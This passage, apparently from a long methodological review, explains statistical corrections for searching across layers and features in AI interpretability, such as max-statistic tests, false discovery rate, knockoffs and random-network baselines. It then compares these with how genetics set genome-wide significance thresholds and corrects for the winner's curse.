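| Linear CKA (overall pattern) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (overall shape, fewer models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
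| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA (similarities among shared neighbours) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The trend in the global measures largely disappeared, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. More capable models are increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but apparently not in how far apart they place them. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Comparisons between video and language models gave similar results.

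All 204 model pairs passed the max-statistic test even on the global measures, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. Vision and language models therefore do share some global structure, but the evidence that they share more of it as they improve is much weaker than it looked.

#### A dispute about the calibration

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the maximum can erase a trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and the threshold $c$ follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real score. Suppose the best real score is 0.55, from a pair whose chance level is 0.20, while another pair has a chance level of 0.50. The shuffled maxima come out near 0.50, so the calibrated score is only about 0.10. Calibrated against its own chance level, the best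 pair would score 0.44. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the best score does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

The result appeared in some model families but not others. The figures are average rank correlations between language-model size and the highest linear CKA across layer pairs.

| Language models | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
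| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three model sizes each, so their figures are weak evidence on their own. But the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when Shi and colleagues used the original study's preprocessing and fixed the layer at mid-depth or at the end. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This problem doesn't affect neighbour overlap, which has the same chance level at every layer.

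Shi and colleagues' reply doesn't explain why their results for unbiased CKA differ from earlier ones. This version of CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly change its trend. Shi and colleagues found shifts of 0.06 or less, but Gröger and colleagues had found a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. The difference may arise because Gröger and colleagues pooled all the models and ranked them by capability, while Shi and colleagues looked at size within each family.

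The max-statistic test is still valid, and its p-value is evidence on whether two models share anything at all. The dispute is about using the calibrated score to measure how much they share, which requires chance levels that are comparable across layers and models.

### Runs of adjacent layers

If a probe beats chance at layers 12, 13 and 14, those results would count as three separate confirmations only if the layers were independent. Researchers often find such a run reassuring because they expect a fluke to be confined to one layer. With independent layers and a 5% false alarm rate at each, three given layers would all give a false alarm with probability $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000, and a 48-layer model would produce a run of three somewhere less than 0.6% of the time.

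But each layer of these models adds an update to the output of the layer before, so neighbouring layers hold similar numbers. A probe that scores above chance by luck at layer 12 will probably do so at layer 13 as well. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, measured how much this similarity weakens the evidence. They wanted to find the first layer where a signal becomes readable, and the obvious rule was to take the first of three consecutive layers above a chance threshold.

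They first tried the rule on simulated data with 65 stages and a weak signal inserted from stage 20 onwards. When the noise at different stages was independent, the rule placed the start at stage 22. When neighbouring stages had a noise correlation of 0.9, it placed the start at stage 1, nineteen stages too early. Resampling the data didn't reveal the mistake, because every resample also produced a starting point. Requiring five consecutive stages gave the correct starting point. The simulation covers one weak signal, and both rules worked on a strong one, so an error of nineteen stages isn't typical.

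The more informative check used a real model, Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. The researchers trained probes at each of its 48 blocks to find the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket. They then shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times, using each shuffle at every block, and counted how often a rule found a signal in the shuffled data.

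| Rule | Shuffled runs with a false signal |
|---|---|
| One block above the threshold | about 70% |
| Three consecutive blocks | 12 to 17% |
| Five consecutive blocks | 4 to 7% |

Requiring three consecutive layers to pass is better than requiring only one, but the false alarm rate is still at least twenty times what it would be if layers were independent. Using the same shuffle at every layer is even more important when testing runs than when testing the maximum across layers, because a fresh shuffle at each layer would break up the chance runs and make the three-layer rule look safe.

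The run length of five is not universal. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues chose it in the simulation and then confirmed that it roughly held the intended 5% false-positive rate in one model, Boltz-1, which is not a language model. A language-model team can calibrate its own threshold by recording the longest run in each shuffled sweep and comparing the longest real run with those. This is the max-statistic test with run length in place of peak height.

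### Searches over thousands of features

A search can also cover features within a layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. One such autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, has 32,768 features at a single layer. If none of them were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass a test for a link to sentiment at the 5% level.

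The Bonferroni correction and the max-statistic test limit the chance of even one false finding, as does the genome-wide threshold in genetics. That is the right aim for a team with one headline result. A team compiling a list of features for further study may prefer to accept a few mistakes in exchange for more real findings. It can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings declared:

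$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{\text{false findings}}{\max(1,\ \text{all findings})}\right]$$

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ at which the p-value is at most $iq/m$, and counts every result up to that rank as a finding. The value $q$ is the false discovery rate the team will tolerate.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) compared these rules on the same data. They used ten candidate properties and 80 discovery questions to test whether Claude Haiku 4.5's errors were concentrated in certain kinds of questions. The max-statistic test at 5% selected three properties. Benjamini–Hochberg selected two at $q = 0.05$ and six at $q = 0.10$. Separate tests with no correction selected four. Benjamini–Hochberg at $q = 0.10$ selected more than the uncorrected tests because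 its cutoff at rank six of ten is $6 \times 0.10 / 10 = 0.06$, which is looser than 0.05.

All six selected properties also passed a check on 80 other questions, so the stricter rules missed real patterns. But five of them describe questions that require a long chain of lookups, so the six are closer to two separate findings. Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors so that any pattern would be due to chance. Benjamini–Hochberg at $q = 0.10$ then selected at least one property in about 5 to 7% of runs, and adding the check on other questions reduced this to about 1.5%.

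#### Knockoffs

Features are often active together. If one feature responds to praise and another tends to be active in the same sentences, both will correlate with positive sentiment, even if the second adds no information about sentiment. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, artificial copies that imitate the correlations among the real features but contain no information about the labels beyond what the real features provide.

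The method trains one classifier on the real features and their knockoffs together. For each feature $j$, it computes

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the real feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. Let $L(t)$ be the number of features that lose by at least $t$, and $N(t)$ the number that win by at least $t$. Then $L(t)$ is an estimate of how many of the $N(t)$ winners are useless. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

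$$1 + L(t) \le q\,N(t)$$

and selects every feature that wins by at least that much.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using the Pythia-70M autoencoder. Estimating the correlations among all 32,768 features would have required far more data, so the study kept only the 512 with the highest average activity. At $q = 0.1$, the procedure selected 129 of them. At most 11 features can have lost by the same margin, because a twelfth would have raised the left-hand side to 13, above the limit of 12.9.

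The 10% is an average over many repetitions, so the share of false findings among these 129 could be higher or lower. It also depends on how well the copies imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them as if the features followed a joint normal distribution, which is doubtful for features that are often exactly zero. The study also goes too far in treating the other 75% as noise, because the method limits false findings among the selected features but not how many real ones it misses.

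### Randomly initialised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. A correction would have removed the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem and a harder one. Many of the field's methods produce plausible findings in networks with random weights, and some of those findings survive a correction for multiple tests.

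Probing results from an untrained language model can survive a max-statistic test because they aren't due to chance. The model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Even if these numbers are random, the same token always gets the same list, and random layers pass much of that information on. A probe can then learn that the lists for words like "awful" go with negative reviews. With enough data, the test would correctly reject the hypothesis that the activations carry no information about sentiment, even though only the probe has learned anything about it.

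To correct for this, the researcher compares the trained network with untrained copies. They randomly re-initialise the weights $B$ times, run the same analysis on each copy, and compute a p-value with the same formula as before. If they are testing the trained network's best layer, they have to compare it with the best layer of each copy.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to each layer of Google's BERT, using 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews clearly beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers still contain information about grammar, but much of it is already present in the tokens, and training added too little at those layers for the test to detect.

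A third experiment used Pythia-160m and the names of places, with a probe that predicted latitude and longitude. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were randomised. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. Training therefore added spatial information in the layers, but far less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

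The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, since Heap and colleagues found interpretable-looking features in randomly initialised language models. A feature can pass the knockoff test because it reliably predicts sentiment, even though a random network might contain one that predicts it just as well. Both results can hold because the tests have different null hypotheses.

| Test | What the researcher replaces | Null hypothesis |
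|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | The labels, at one layer named in advance | This layer carries no information about the label |
| Max-statistic test | The labels, with the same shuffle at every layer | No layer carries any information about the label |
| Calibrated run of layers | The labels, with the same shuffle at every layer | The same, but with the longest run as the evidence |
| Knockoffs | Each feature, by an artificial copy | This feature adds nothing about the label beyond the other features |
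| Random network | All the weights | The trained network scores no better than an untrained one of the same design |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The weights above the embeddings | The trained layers do no better than random ones on the same embeddings |

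## How genetics set a threshold for a genome-wide search

Geneticists had to deal with results that stand out by chance earlier than interpretability researchers did, and on a much larger scale. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests up to millions of genetic variants, places in the DNA where people differ, for a link to a trait such as height or depression. With a million independent tests and a 5% false alarm rate, about 50,000 variants would pass by chance. After many earlier findings failed to hold up, the field adopted a very strict significance threshold and a narrow definition of replication, both of which it still uses.

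### Candidate genes

In the 1990s and early 2000s, measuring variants was expensive, so researchers tested only a few, in genes they had biological reasons to suspect. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a search for work on depression's genetic associations returned more than 1,500 articles, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Few groups agreed. Researchers had pooled the results for 26 of the genes and found a significant result for seven. That is more than chance would produce, but pooling can't remove the bias if teams publish mainly their successes.

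The most studied variant, 5-HTTLPR, lies in a gene that helps recycle serotonin, the brain chemical that many antidepressants act on. In the early 2000s, Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version of this variant. Other researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times by 2018, and many looked for similar interactions between genes and environment. The median sample in 103 such studies from 2000 to 2009 was 345 people. In these studies, 96% of the novel findings were significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate them. The failed attempts had larger samples than the successful ones.

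Geneticists later tested the idea on data from 621,214 people. They chose 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten depression studies, and preregistered their main analysis, which covered the 16 most studied variants. They tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, and used a lenient significance threshold of 0.05/16. Only one result passed, a link between a variant of the COMT gene and the severity of current symptoms. Each copy of the variant changed the severity score by less than 2%, and because they tested so many outcomes, even this link may be due to chance. 5-HTTLPR had no clear effect, alone or in combination with trauma. As a group, the 18 genes were no more related to depression than other genes.

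Poor measurement is unlikely to explain the failure to find the genetic effects reported in the earlier literature. In the same data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about two thirds, and the samples had a better than 99.99% chance of detecting genetic effects as large as those reported earlier.

Real effects turned out to be far smaller. In a genome-wide study of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest evidence raised the odds of depression by only 4.4%. A study needs about 34,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but with 345 people the chance is about 6%. At such low power, significant results greatly exaggerate the true effect.

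Cheap chips that measure hundreds of thousands of genetic variants at once let researchers search the genome without first guessing which genes mattered. *How to Interpret a Genome-wide Association Study* (Pearson and Manolio, 2008) reports that within two years, genome-wide studies had found and replicated nearly 100 locations in the genome for as many as 40 common diseases. Candidate-gene studies of depression still appear, but *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review of research on genes and exercise, warns that a single common variant is unlikely to have a large and reliable effect of this kind.

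### Where the threshold comes from

The genome-wide threshold is a Bonferroni correction with a divisor of one million:

$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

Studies of 500,000 variants and of ten million both use this threshold, because the divisor is the effective number of independent tests. This is the number of unrelated tests that would carry the same risk of a false alarm as testing every common variant in the genome. A variant is common if its rarer version makes up more than 5% of the copies in the population.

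Variants outnumber independent tests because people inherit DNA in long stretches. A person who carries one variant therefore tends to carry the nearby variants too. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium and measure it by $r^2$, which is 1 when one variant perfectly predicts the other and 0 when it gives no information about the other. Two variants with an $r^2$ of 1 always produce the same p-value, so testing the second adds no risk of a false alarm.

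The International HapMap Consortium, which mapped common human variation, estimated that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* scales this up to the whole genome, which has about 3 billion letters:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} \times 150 = 900{,}000$$

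It rounds the answer to between 900,000 and a million tests.

The threshold is older than this estimate. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) recount in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* that the first well-known proposal assumed 100,000 genes, five variants in each, and a one-sided test for each of the two versions of every variant. Those assumptions are now obsolete, but they also gave a million tests, and that number is still used.

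Dudbridge and Gusnanto checked the threshold with what was in effect a max-statistic test, using the smallest p-value in place of the highest score. They took genetic data from 2,989 British volunteers, labelled a random half of them as patients, tested every variant and kept the smallest p-value. In 5% of 10,000 repetitions, that p-value fell below $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$. This is the right threshold for the 359,491 variants they tested, and dividing 0.05 by it gives about 228,000 effective tests.

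They then repeated the calculation on random subsets of the variants and fitted a curve to the results:

$$M(x) = \frac{\mu x}{k + x}$$

Here $x$ is the number of variants as a multiple of the number in the original data, $M$ is the effective number of tests, $\mu$ is its ceiling, and $k$ is the value of $x$ at which $M$ reaches half the ceiling. At first almost every added variant is a new test, but as a study measures more of them, most additions repeat their neighbours and $M$ levels off. With an allowance for the sex chromosomes, the ceiling came to about 693,000 tests, which gives a threshold of $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$. This threshold is close to the HapMap figure, but the ceiling is three times the highest value observed, so it depends on the shape of the curve.

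The levelling off explains why a denser study doesn't need a stricter threshold. A sparser study could still argue for a looser one, since the max-statistic test corrects only for the variants actually tested. Dudbridge and Gusnanto object that a p-value means little without the odds that the variant was involved in the first place:

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\alpha}$$

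where $\alpha$ is the significance threshold. Someone who picks one variant at random and gets $p = 0.05$ has run only one test, but the finding is almost certainly false. Suppose that 10 of a million regions affect a disease and that a study has 50% power. The odds before the study are 1 to 100,000. A result that passes at 0.05 improves them to only 1 to 10,000, while one that passes at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ has odds of 10 to 1 in its favour, and one that passes at $5 \times 10^{-8}$ has odds of 100 to 1.

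In 2007, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium used this reasoning to choose $5 \times 10^{-7}$ as its cutoff. It reported 21 associations, and according to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, other studies have replicated nearly all of them. The field then moved to the stricter threshold.

The figure of a million tests applies to common variants, populations with European patterns of linkage, and a single trait. Researchers who also search over traits have to divide the threshold by the number of traits. *The genetic landscape of human functional brain connectivity* tests 18,852 genes against 3,321 connections between brain regions, so its threshold for genes is about $8 \times 10^{-10}$.

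### Real associations that miss the threshold

Critics object that such a strict threshold discards real findings. Some of the evidence comes from associations that narrowly missed it, with p-values between $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. Researchers added later data for 26 of these associations, and 19 then crossed the threshold. This test is lenient because the combined analysis includes the original result, so a near miss needs only a little more support to cross.

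Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021) used a better check in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*. They took early studies of five traits, loosened the threshold tenfold to $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and looked up the additional findings in much larger later studies of the same traits. They counted by locus, a cluster of linked variants that geneticists treat as one finding.

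| Trait | People in the early study | Loci at $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Loci added at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Of those added, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 133,653 | 157 | 61 | 60 |
| Body mass index | 123,865 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| HDL cholesterol | 19,840 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| LDL cholesterol | 19,840 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Triglycerides | 19,840 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

For height, the strict threshold excluded 60 real loci and one false one. The later studies included the people from the early ones, so the confirmation isn't fully independent, but the later studies were more than five times as large. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew which loci were real. In the simulations, 90 to 93% of the added loci were real in the two large studies and 77 to 87% in the three smaller ones.

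With a million independent tests, the number of false findings between the two thresholds should average $1{,}000{,}000 \times (5 \times 10^{-7} - 5 \times 10^{-8})$, or 0.45, regardless of sample size. A larger sample makes more real effects detectable, so a large study gains many real loci in this range while the average number of false ones stays the same.

Controlling the false discovery rate recovers even more loci. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%, adapted to count each locus once, the early height study would have reported 351 confirmed loci and 2 unconfirmed ones. Chen and colleagues still recommend the strict threshold when each finding leads to expensive work, such as breeding an animal model, and the looser one when a few false leads do little harm.

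### What counts as replication

Geneticists also expect a finding that passes the threshold to be replicated. Clarke, Carter and colleagues note in *Fine mapping versus replication in whole-genome association studies* that supposed replications in the older literature often involved a different variant, a different version of the same variant or a different trait. For example, a study of Irish families linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia. Several European studies seemed to confirm the link, but they implicated different versions of the gene.

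A working group convened by two American research institutes described this case in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007) and proposed criteria for replication. The replication should use a new sample, large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect, and study the same or a very similar trait in a similar population. The effect should appear at the same variant, or one whose $r^2$ with it is close to 1, and have the same direction and a similar size.

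These conditions limit the ways a chance result can look like a confirmation. If a variant has no effect, a new sample has a 5% chance of showing a significant effect, but only a 2.5% chance of showing one in the original direction. If the team can also choose among 20 independent variants nearby, the chance that at least one is significant in a given direction rises to about 40%. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) calls a test of the original variant "exact" replication and a search of the surrounding region "local" replication, which needs its own correction for multiple tests.

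The replication doesn't have to pass $5 \times 10^{-8}$ again, because the team tests only a short list. The brain connectivity study found 208 associations between a locus and a connection, so it used a threshold of 0.05/208 in a separate sample of 3,708 people. It also required the same direction of effect and accepted a substitute variant only if its $r^2$ with the original was above 0.9.

### How often GWAS findings replicate

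Even a real effect can fail to replicate if the second study is too small, so a replication rate means little without an expected rate to compare it with. Palmer and Pe’er (2017) calculated an expected rate in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*. They collected all 332 papers in the main GWAS catalogue that studied a measurable quantity, such as height, and included a replication attempt. Only 100 reported enough information to be usable, and these contained 1,652 independent loci.

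For each locus, Palmer and Pe'er reduced the effect found in the first sample to correct for the winner's curse, using a formula that needs only published figures. They then used the corrected effect and the size of the second sample to compute the probability of a significant replication. The sum of these probabilities across loci is the expected number of replications.

Based on the uncorrected effects, 1,498 of the 1,652 loci should have replicated at the 5% level, but only 793 did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the expected number to 888, which accounted for most of the gap. The remaining shortfall of 95 was too large to be due to chance.

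They found two further causes. In 13 papers, the first and second samples had different continental ancestries. Another 48 reported a single sample size for all variants, although some variants had data for fewer people, which made the replications look more powerful than they were. The remaining 39 papers had similar ancestry in both samples and reported a separate sample size for each locus.

| Papers | Loci | Threshold for replication | Expected after correction | Observed |
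|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1,652 | 0.05 | 888 | 793 |
| All 100 | 1,652 | 0.05 divided by the paper's number of loci | 610 | 519 |
| The 39 | 707 | 0.05 | 458 | 457 |
| The 39 | 707 | 0.05 divided by the paper's number of loci | 316 | 304 |

The match between 458 and 457 is partly luck, because chance could easily move the count by ten in either direction. The gap at the stricter threshold, 304 against 316, could also be chance. The predictions for these 39 papers failed badly without the correction for the winner's curse.

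The 39 papers are a selected subset, and Palmer and Pe'er compared several ways of dividing the data. But both filters have a clear rationale, and the fit improved more than it did in random subsets with the same statistical power. When Palmer and Pe'er put the maximum sample sizes back into the calculation for the same 39 papers, the predictions no longer fitted.

These results apply to teams that replicate their own findings, and Palmer and Pe'er warn that independent teams may do worse. The 39 papers are only 12% of the 332. At least 58% of the papers had not reported enough to support their claims of replication. Papers in more prestigious journals tended to replicate more loci than their sample sizes could explain, which suggests that journals select for successful replications too. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association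 studies*, find that the winner's curse alone often doesn't fully explain replication rates, and add a term for differences between studies.

### Replication across ancestries

In the 13 papers where ancestry differed between samples, the loci most likely to replicate did so less often than expected. Palmer and Pe'er attribute this to linkage. A GWAS usually finds a marker, a variant that people tend to inherit along with the one that affects the trait. In a population with a different history, people may not inherit the two together, so the marker can lose its association with the trait even if the causal variant has the same effect.

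Testing a marker in $N$ people has about the same power as testing the causal variant directly in $r^2N$ people. If $r^2$ is 0.9 in the first population and 0.3 in the second, the second study needs three times as many people for the same power.

The causal variant could also have a different effect in another population, and failed replications alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Palmer and Pe'er also couldn't fully separate ancestry from poor reporting, because only four of the 13 papers gave a sample size for each locus.

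For these reasons, the 2007 working group advised that failure to replicate a finding in a different population doesn't necessarily refute it, while success should increase confidence in it. Differences between populations also helped researchers narrow down the region that matters in the diabetes gene TCF7L2, because not all the variants that predict diabetes in one population do so in West Africa and East Asia.

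### How far the comparison with AI research holds

These papers are about human genetics, so the parallels with language models are inferences, except where AI researchers have made the same point about their own field.

Gröger and colleagues observe that correlation between neighbouring layers reduces the effective number of comparisons. Correlation between linked variants has the same effect in genetics. Dudbridge and Gusnanto tried estimating the effective number of tests directly from the correlations between variants, without shuffling. This gave 33,279 tests where shuffling gave 227,838, so a threshold based on it would have been almost seven times too lenient. An AI team that estimates the effective number of layers from their correlations could make the same error.

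Linkage is a property of a population, so geneticists could estimate once that a genome-wide search is equivalent to a million independent tests, and all use that figure. A search over layers has no such shared figure, because the correlation between layers' scores depends on the model, the prompts and the metric, so each team has to run its own shuffles.

Interpretability also has no agreed list of tests. The genome has a fixed set of common variants, and the effective number of independent tests levels off as a study measures more variants. Nobody has shown a similar limit for steering or probing, where a team can always add another prompt template, steering strength, metric or set of autoencoder features. A field-wide threshold would need such a limit, or at least an agreed list.

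Copying the genetic threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ would make little sense in a search over layers. With 50 prompts and a 50% success rate by chance, a layer would need 44 successes to pass, compared with 36 under a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers. The genetic threshold is so strict partly because few variants affect any one trait, whereas many layers of a model may respond to the same steering method. The odds that a given layer works are therefore much better before the test, so a team needs less evidence to conclude that it does.

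The distinction between exact and local replication also applies well to layers, though this is again an inference. Testing layer 14 in a second model is like testing the original variant in a second population, and running a new sweep in that model is like searching the region around the variant. If layer 14 fails but the new sweep succeeds on fresh prompts, the method works in the second model, but at a different layer. Raj's results look like an example, since the best layers were at different depths in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

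Model families resemble ancestries only loosely. Models in a family share much of their design and training data, as people of one ancestry share stretches of DNA, and a location that works in one family may not work in another. But geneticists can measure linkage, which gives them a reason to expect a particular marker to fail in a particular population. AI researchers have no comparable way to predict where a steering vector will fail. They can, however, change a model's activations and observe the result, while a GWAS can only record which variants and traits occur together.

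*Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* argues that replication and generalisation are separate questions that need different samples, with the replication sample as uniform as possible and the generalisation sample as varied as possible. This distinction fits AI research even better. Fresh prompts in the same model would test whether a steering result replicates, and models kept out of the search would test whether it generalises.

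The number of available models limits how well anyone can answer the second question. Geneticists can sample hundreds of thousands of people and leave out close relatives. Da Silva and colleagues' comparison of steering methods covered up to 36 models, about a tenth of the median sample in the failed candidate-gene literature. Models from the same family are also, in effect, close relatives. Steering effects can be far larger than a 4.4% change in odds, so a few dozen models may be enough to detect a typical effect, but they give a much rougher idea of how the effect varies between families.

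## Correcting an inflated estimate without new data

Palmer and Pe'er corrected estimates of genetic effects for the winner's curse using only published figures. An AI team may want to do the same when it can't run another experiment or is judging someone else's result. It can estimate how much luck contributed to the result if it knows how the original researchers selected it. Conditional likelihood uses only the result and the cutoff it had to pass, shrinkage uses the scores of all the candidates, and the bootstrap repeats the search on resampled data.

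### Conditional likelihood

Suppose a team measures one steering effect, at a layer it named in advance, and reports it only if it is statistically significant. Dividing the effect by its standard error gives a z-score. Without selection, the z-score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around $\mu$, the true effect measured in standard errors. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, however, readers see the result only if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The results they see follow the outer parts of the bell curve, rescaled so that the total probability is 1:

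$$L(\mu) = \frac{\phi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(\mu-c) + \Phi(-\mu-c)}, \qquad c = 1.96$$

The numerator is the usual normal density. The denominator is the probability that a study with true value $\mu$ passes the cutoff in either direction. Without it, the most likely value of $\mu$ would be $z$ itself. With it, smaller values of $\mu$ become more plausible, because weak effects that pass the cutoff usually land just beyond it. Setting the derivative of $\log L$ to zero gives

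$$z = \mu + \frac{\phi(\mu-c) - \phi(\mu+c)}{\Phi(\mu-c) + \Phi(-\mu-c)}$$

The right-hand side is the average z-score of the results that pass when the true value is $\mu$. The corrected estimate is the value of $\mu$ that makes this average equal the observed z-score. A computer can solve for it quickly.

| Observed z | 1.96 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected z | 0.48 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 2.52 | 3.94 |

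With 50 prompts, the standard error of a steering effect is about 7 points, so a z of 2.3 is a change of about 16 points. The correction reduces this estimate to about 5 points. Even if the vector did nothing, 43% of the results that reached significance would be at least 16 points from zero, so a barely significant effect is weak evidence if readers would never have seen an insignificant one. The correction hardly changes an estimate of 28 points, which is a z of 4.

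The corrected value is also very unstable near the cutoff. Two more successes out of 50 would raise the observed z from 2.5 to slightly above 3 and the corrected effect from 8 points to about 18.

The formula assumes normal errors, a known standard error, and that the cutoff was the only filter. If the team would have published any result, the estimate needs no correction, and the formula would make the effect look too small. If the team also picked the best of 32 layers, the formula ignores that choice. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's method accounts for it by conditioning on which candidate won. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners* that the method's confidence intervals can become infinitely wide when the top candidates are close. To limit the width, Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid version that uses a more conservative interval.

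### Shrinkage

Shrinkage treats the other candidates as evidence about the winner. It pulls each score $y_i$ towards the average of all the scores, $\bar y$:

$$\text{corrected score} = \bar y + h\,(y_i - \bar y), \qquad h = \frac{d^2}{d^2+s^2}$$

Here $d$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and $s$ is the measurement error, so $h$ is the share of the winner's lead that is real, as in Hu and Tang's formula. A team can estimate $h$ from the sweep. The variance of the observed scores should be about $d^2 + s^2$, so subtracting $s^2$ leaves $d^2$. Suppose 32 layers score 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points and independent errors of 6.9 points. Then $d^2$ is about 96 − 48 = 48, $h$ is 0.5, and the estimate for the best layer falls from 80% to 70%. Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior distribution from the data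 instead of assuming it.

When layers share prompts, $s$ should include only each layer's own error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each layer's own error is about 4.8 instead of 48. This raises $h$ to 0.95, and the best layer's 80% becomes 79%. A team that mistakenly used the full standard error would remove half of a lead that was almost entirely real. Shrinkage does not correct the shared error, which shifts the average along with every layer's score.

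The formula works best when the true effects follow a roughly normal distribution. Suppose steering succeeds 80% of the time at one layer and 50% of the time at the other 31, with a standard error of 7 points. The single good layer adds little to the overall variance, so the formula treats most of its lead as noise. If the layer scores its true 80%, shrinkage typically lowers its estimate to about 62%. Berman and colleagues warn of this downward bias and caution that the estimate of $d^2$ is unreliable with few candidates. That estimate can even be negative, in which case researchers set it to zero and every candidate gets the average score.

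Geneticists, who have a million candidates, don't need to assume a normal distribution of true effects. They can use Tweedie's formula:

$$E(\mu \mid z) = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the density of the observed z-scores across all variants. Beyond the peak, the density falls as $z$ rises, so the slope is negative and the formula reduces the estimate. If the density falls steeply, slightly smaller scores are much more common, so a given score is more likely to reflect a smaller effect inflated by chance. Researchers have to estimate the slope far out in the tail, where there are few scores. A search over thousands of autoencoder features might supply enough of them, but a search over 32 layers would not.

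### The bootstrap

The bootstrap repeats the search to estimate how much luck inflated the winning score. Researchers draw new samples from their original data with replacement and choose a winner in each sample. Treating the original data as the whole population, they measure how far each winner's score in its sample exceeds its score in the original data. They then subtract the average excess from the published score.

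Geneticists turned this idea into a program called BR-squared in 2011. It resamples the people in a study and repeats the genome-wide search in each resample, using the original rule for selecting variants. It then estimates each selected effect twice, once from the people in the resample and once from the people left out. To estimate the bias at each rank, it averages the difference between the two estimates, adjusting for how common the variants are and for the correlation between the estimates.

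The developers of BR-squared tried it on a psoriasis study that had tested about 440,000 genetic variants in 1,359 patients and 1,400 controls. A follow-up with about 5,000 people in each group had supported ten of the leading variants. For eight of those ten, BR-squared cut the estimated effect by more than 60%, and the corrected values were much closer to the follow-up estimates.

The sample size needed for a replication is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Halving the estimate quadruples the number of people needed, and cutting it by 60% raises the number more than sixfold. For example, one genetic variant seemed in the first study to raise the odds of psoriasis by 36%. If that estimate were correct, 2,000 patients and 2,000 controls would be enough for a replication. The follow-up had more than twice as many, but it found an increase of only 7% and no significant link.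 If 7% is the true effect, a replication would need about 41,000 people in each group, so the failed replication is weak evidence that the variant has no effect.

Correcting only for a cutoff can leave most of the inflation in place. A study of blood sugar in patients with type 1 diabetes tested 841,342 variants, and only one passed the genome-wide threshold, with an estimated effect of 0.045. Conditional likelihood, which corrects only for the threshold, reduced the estimate to 0.032. BR-squared, which also corrects for the variant having ranked first, reduced it to 0.003. In a separate group of patients, the estimate was 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.01. This is much closer to the BR-squared estimate than to the other two, but it is only one variant.

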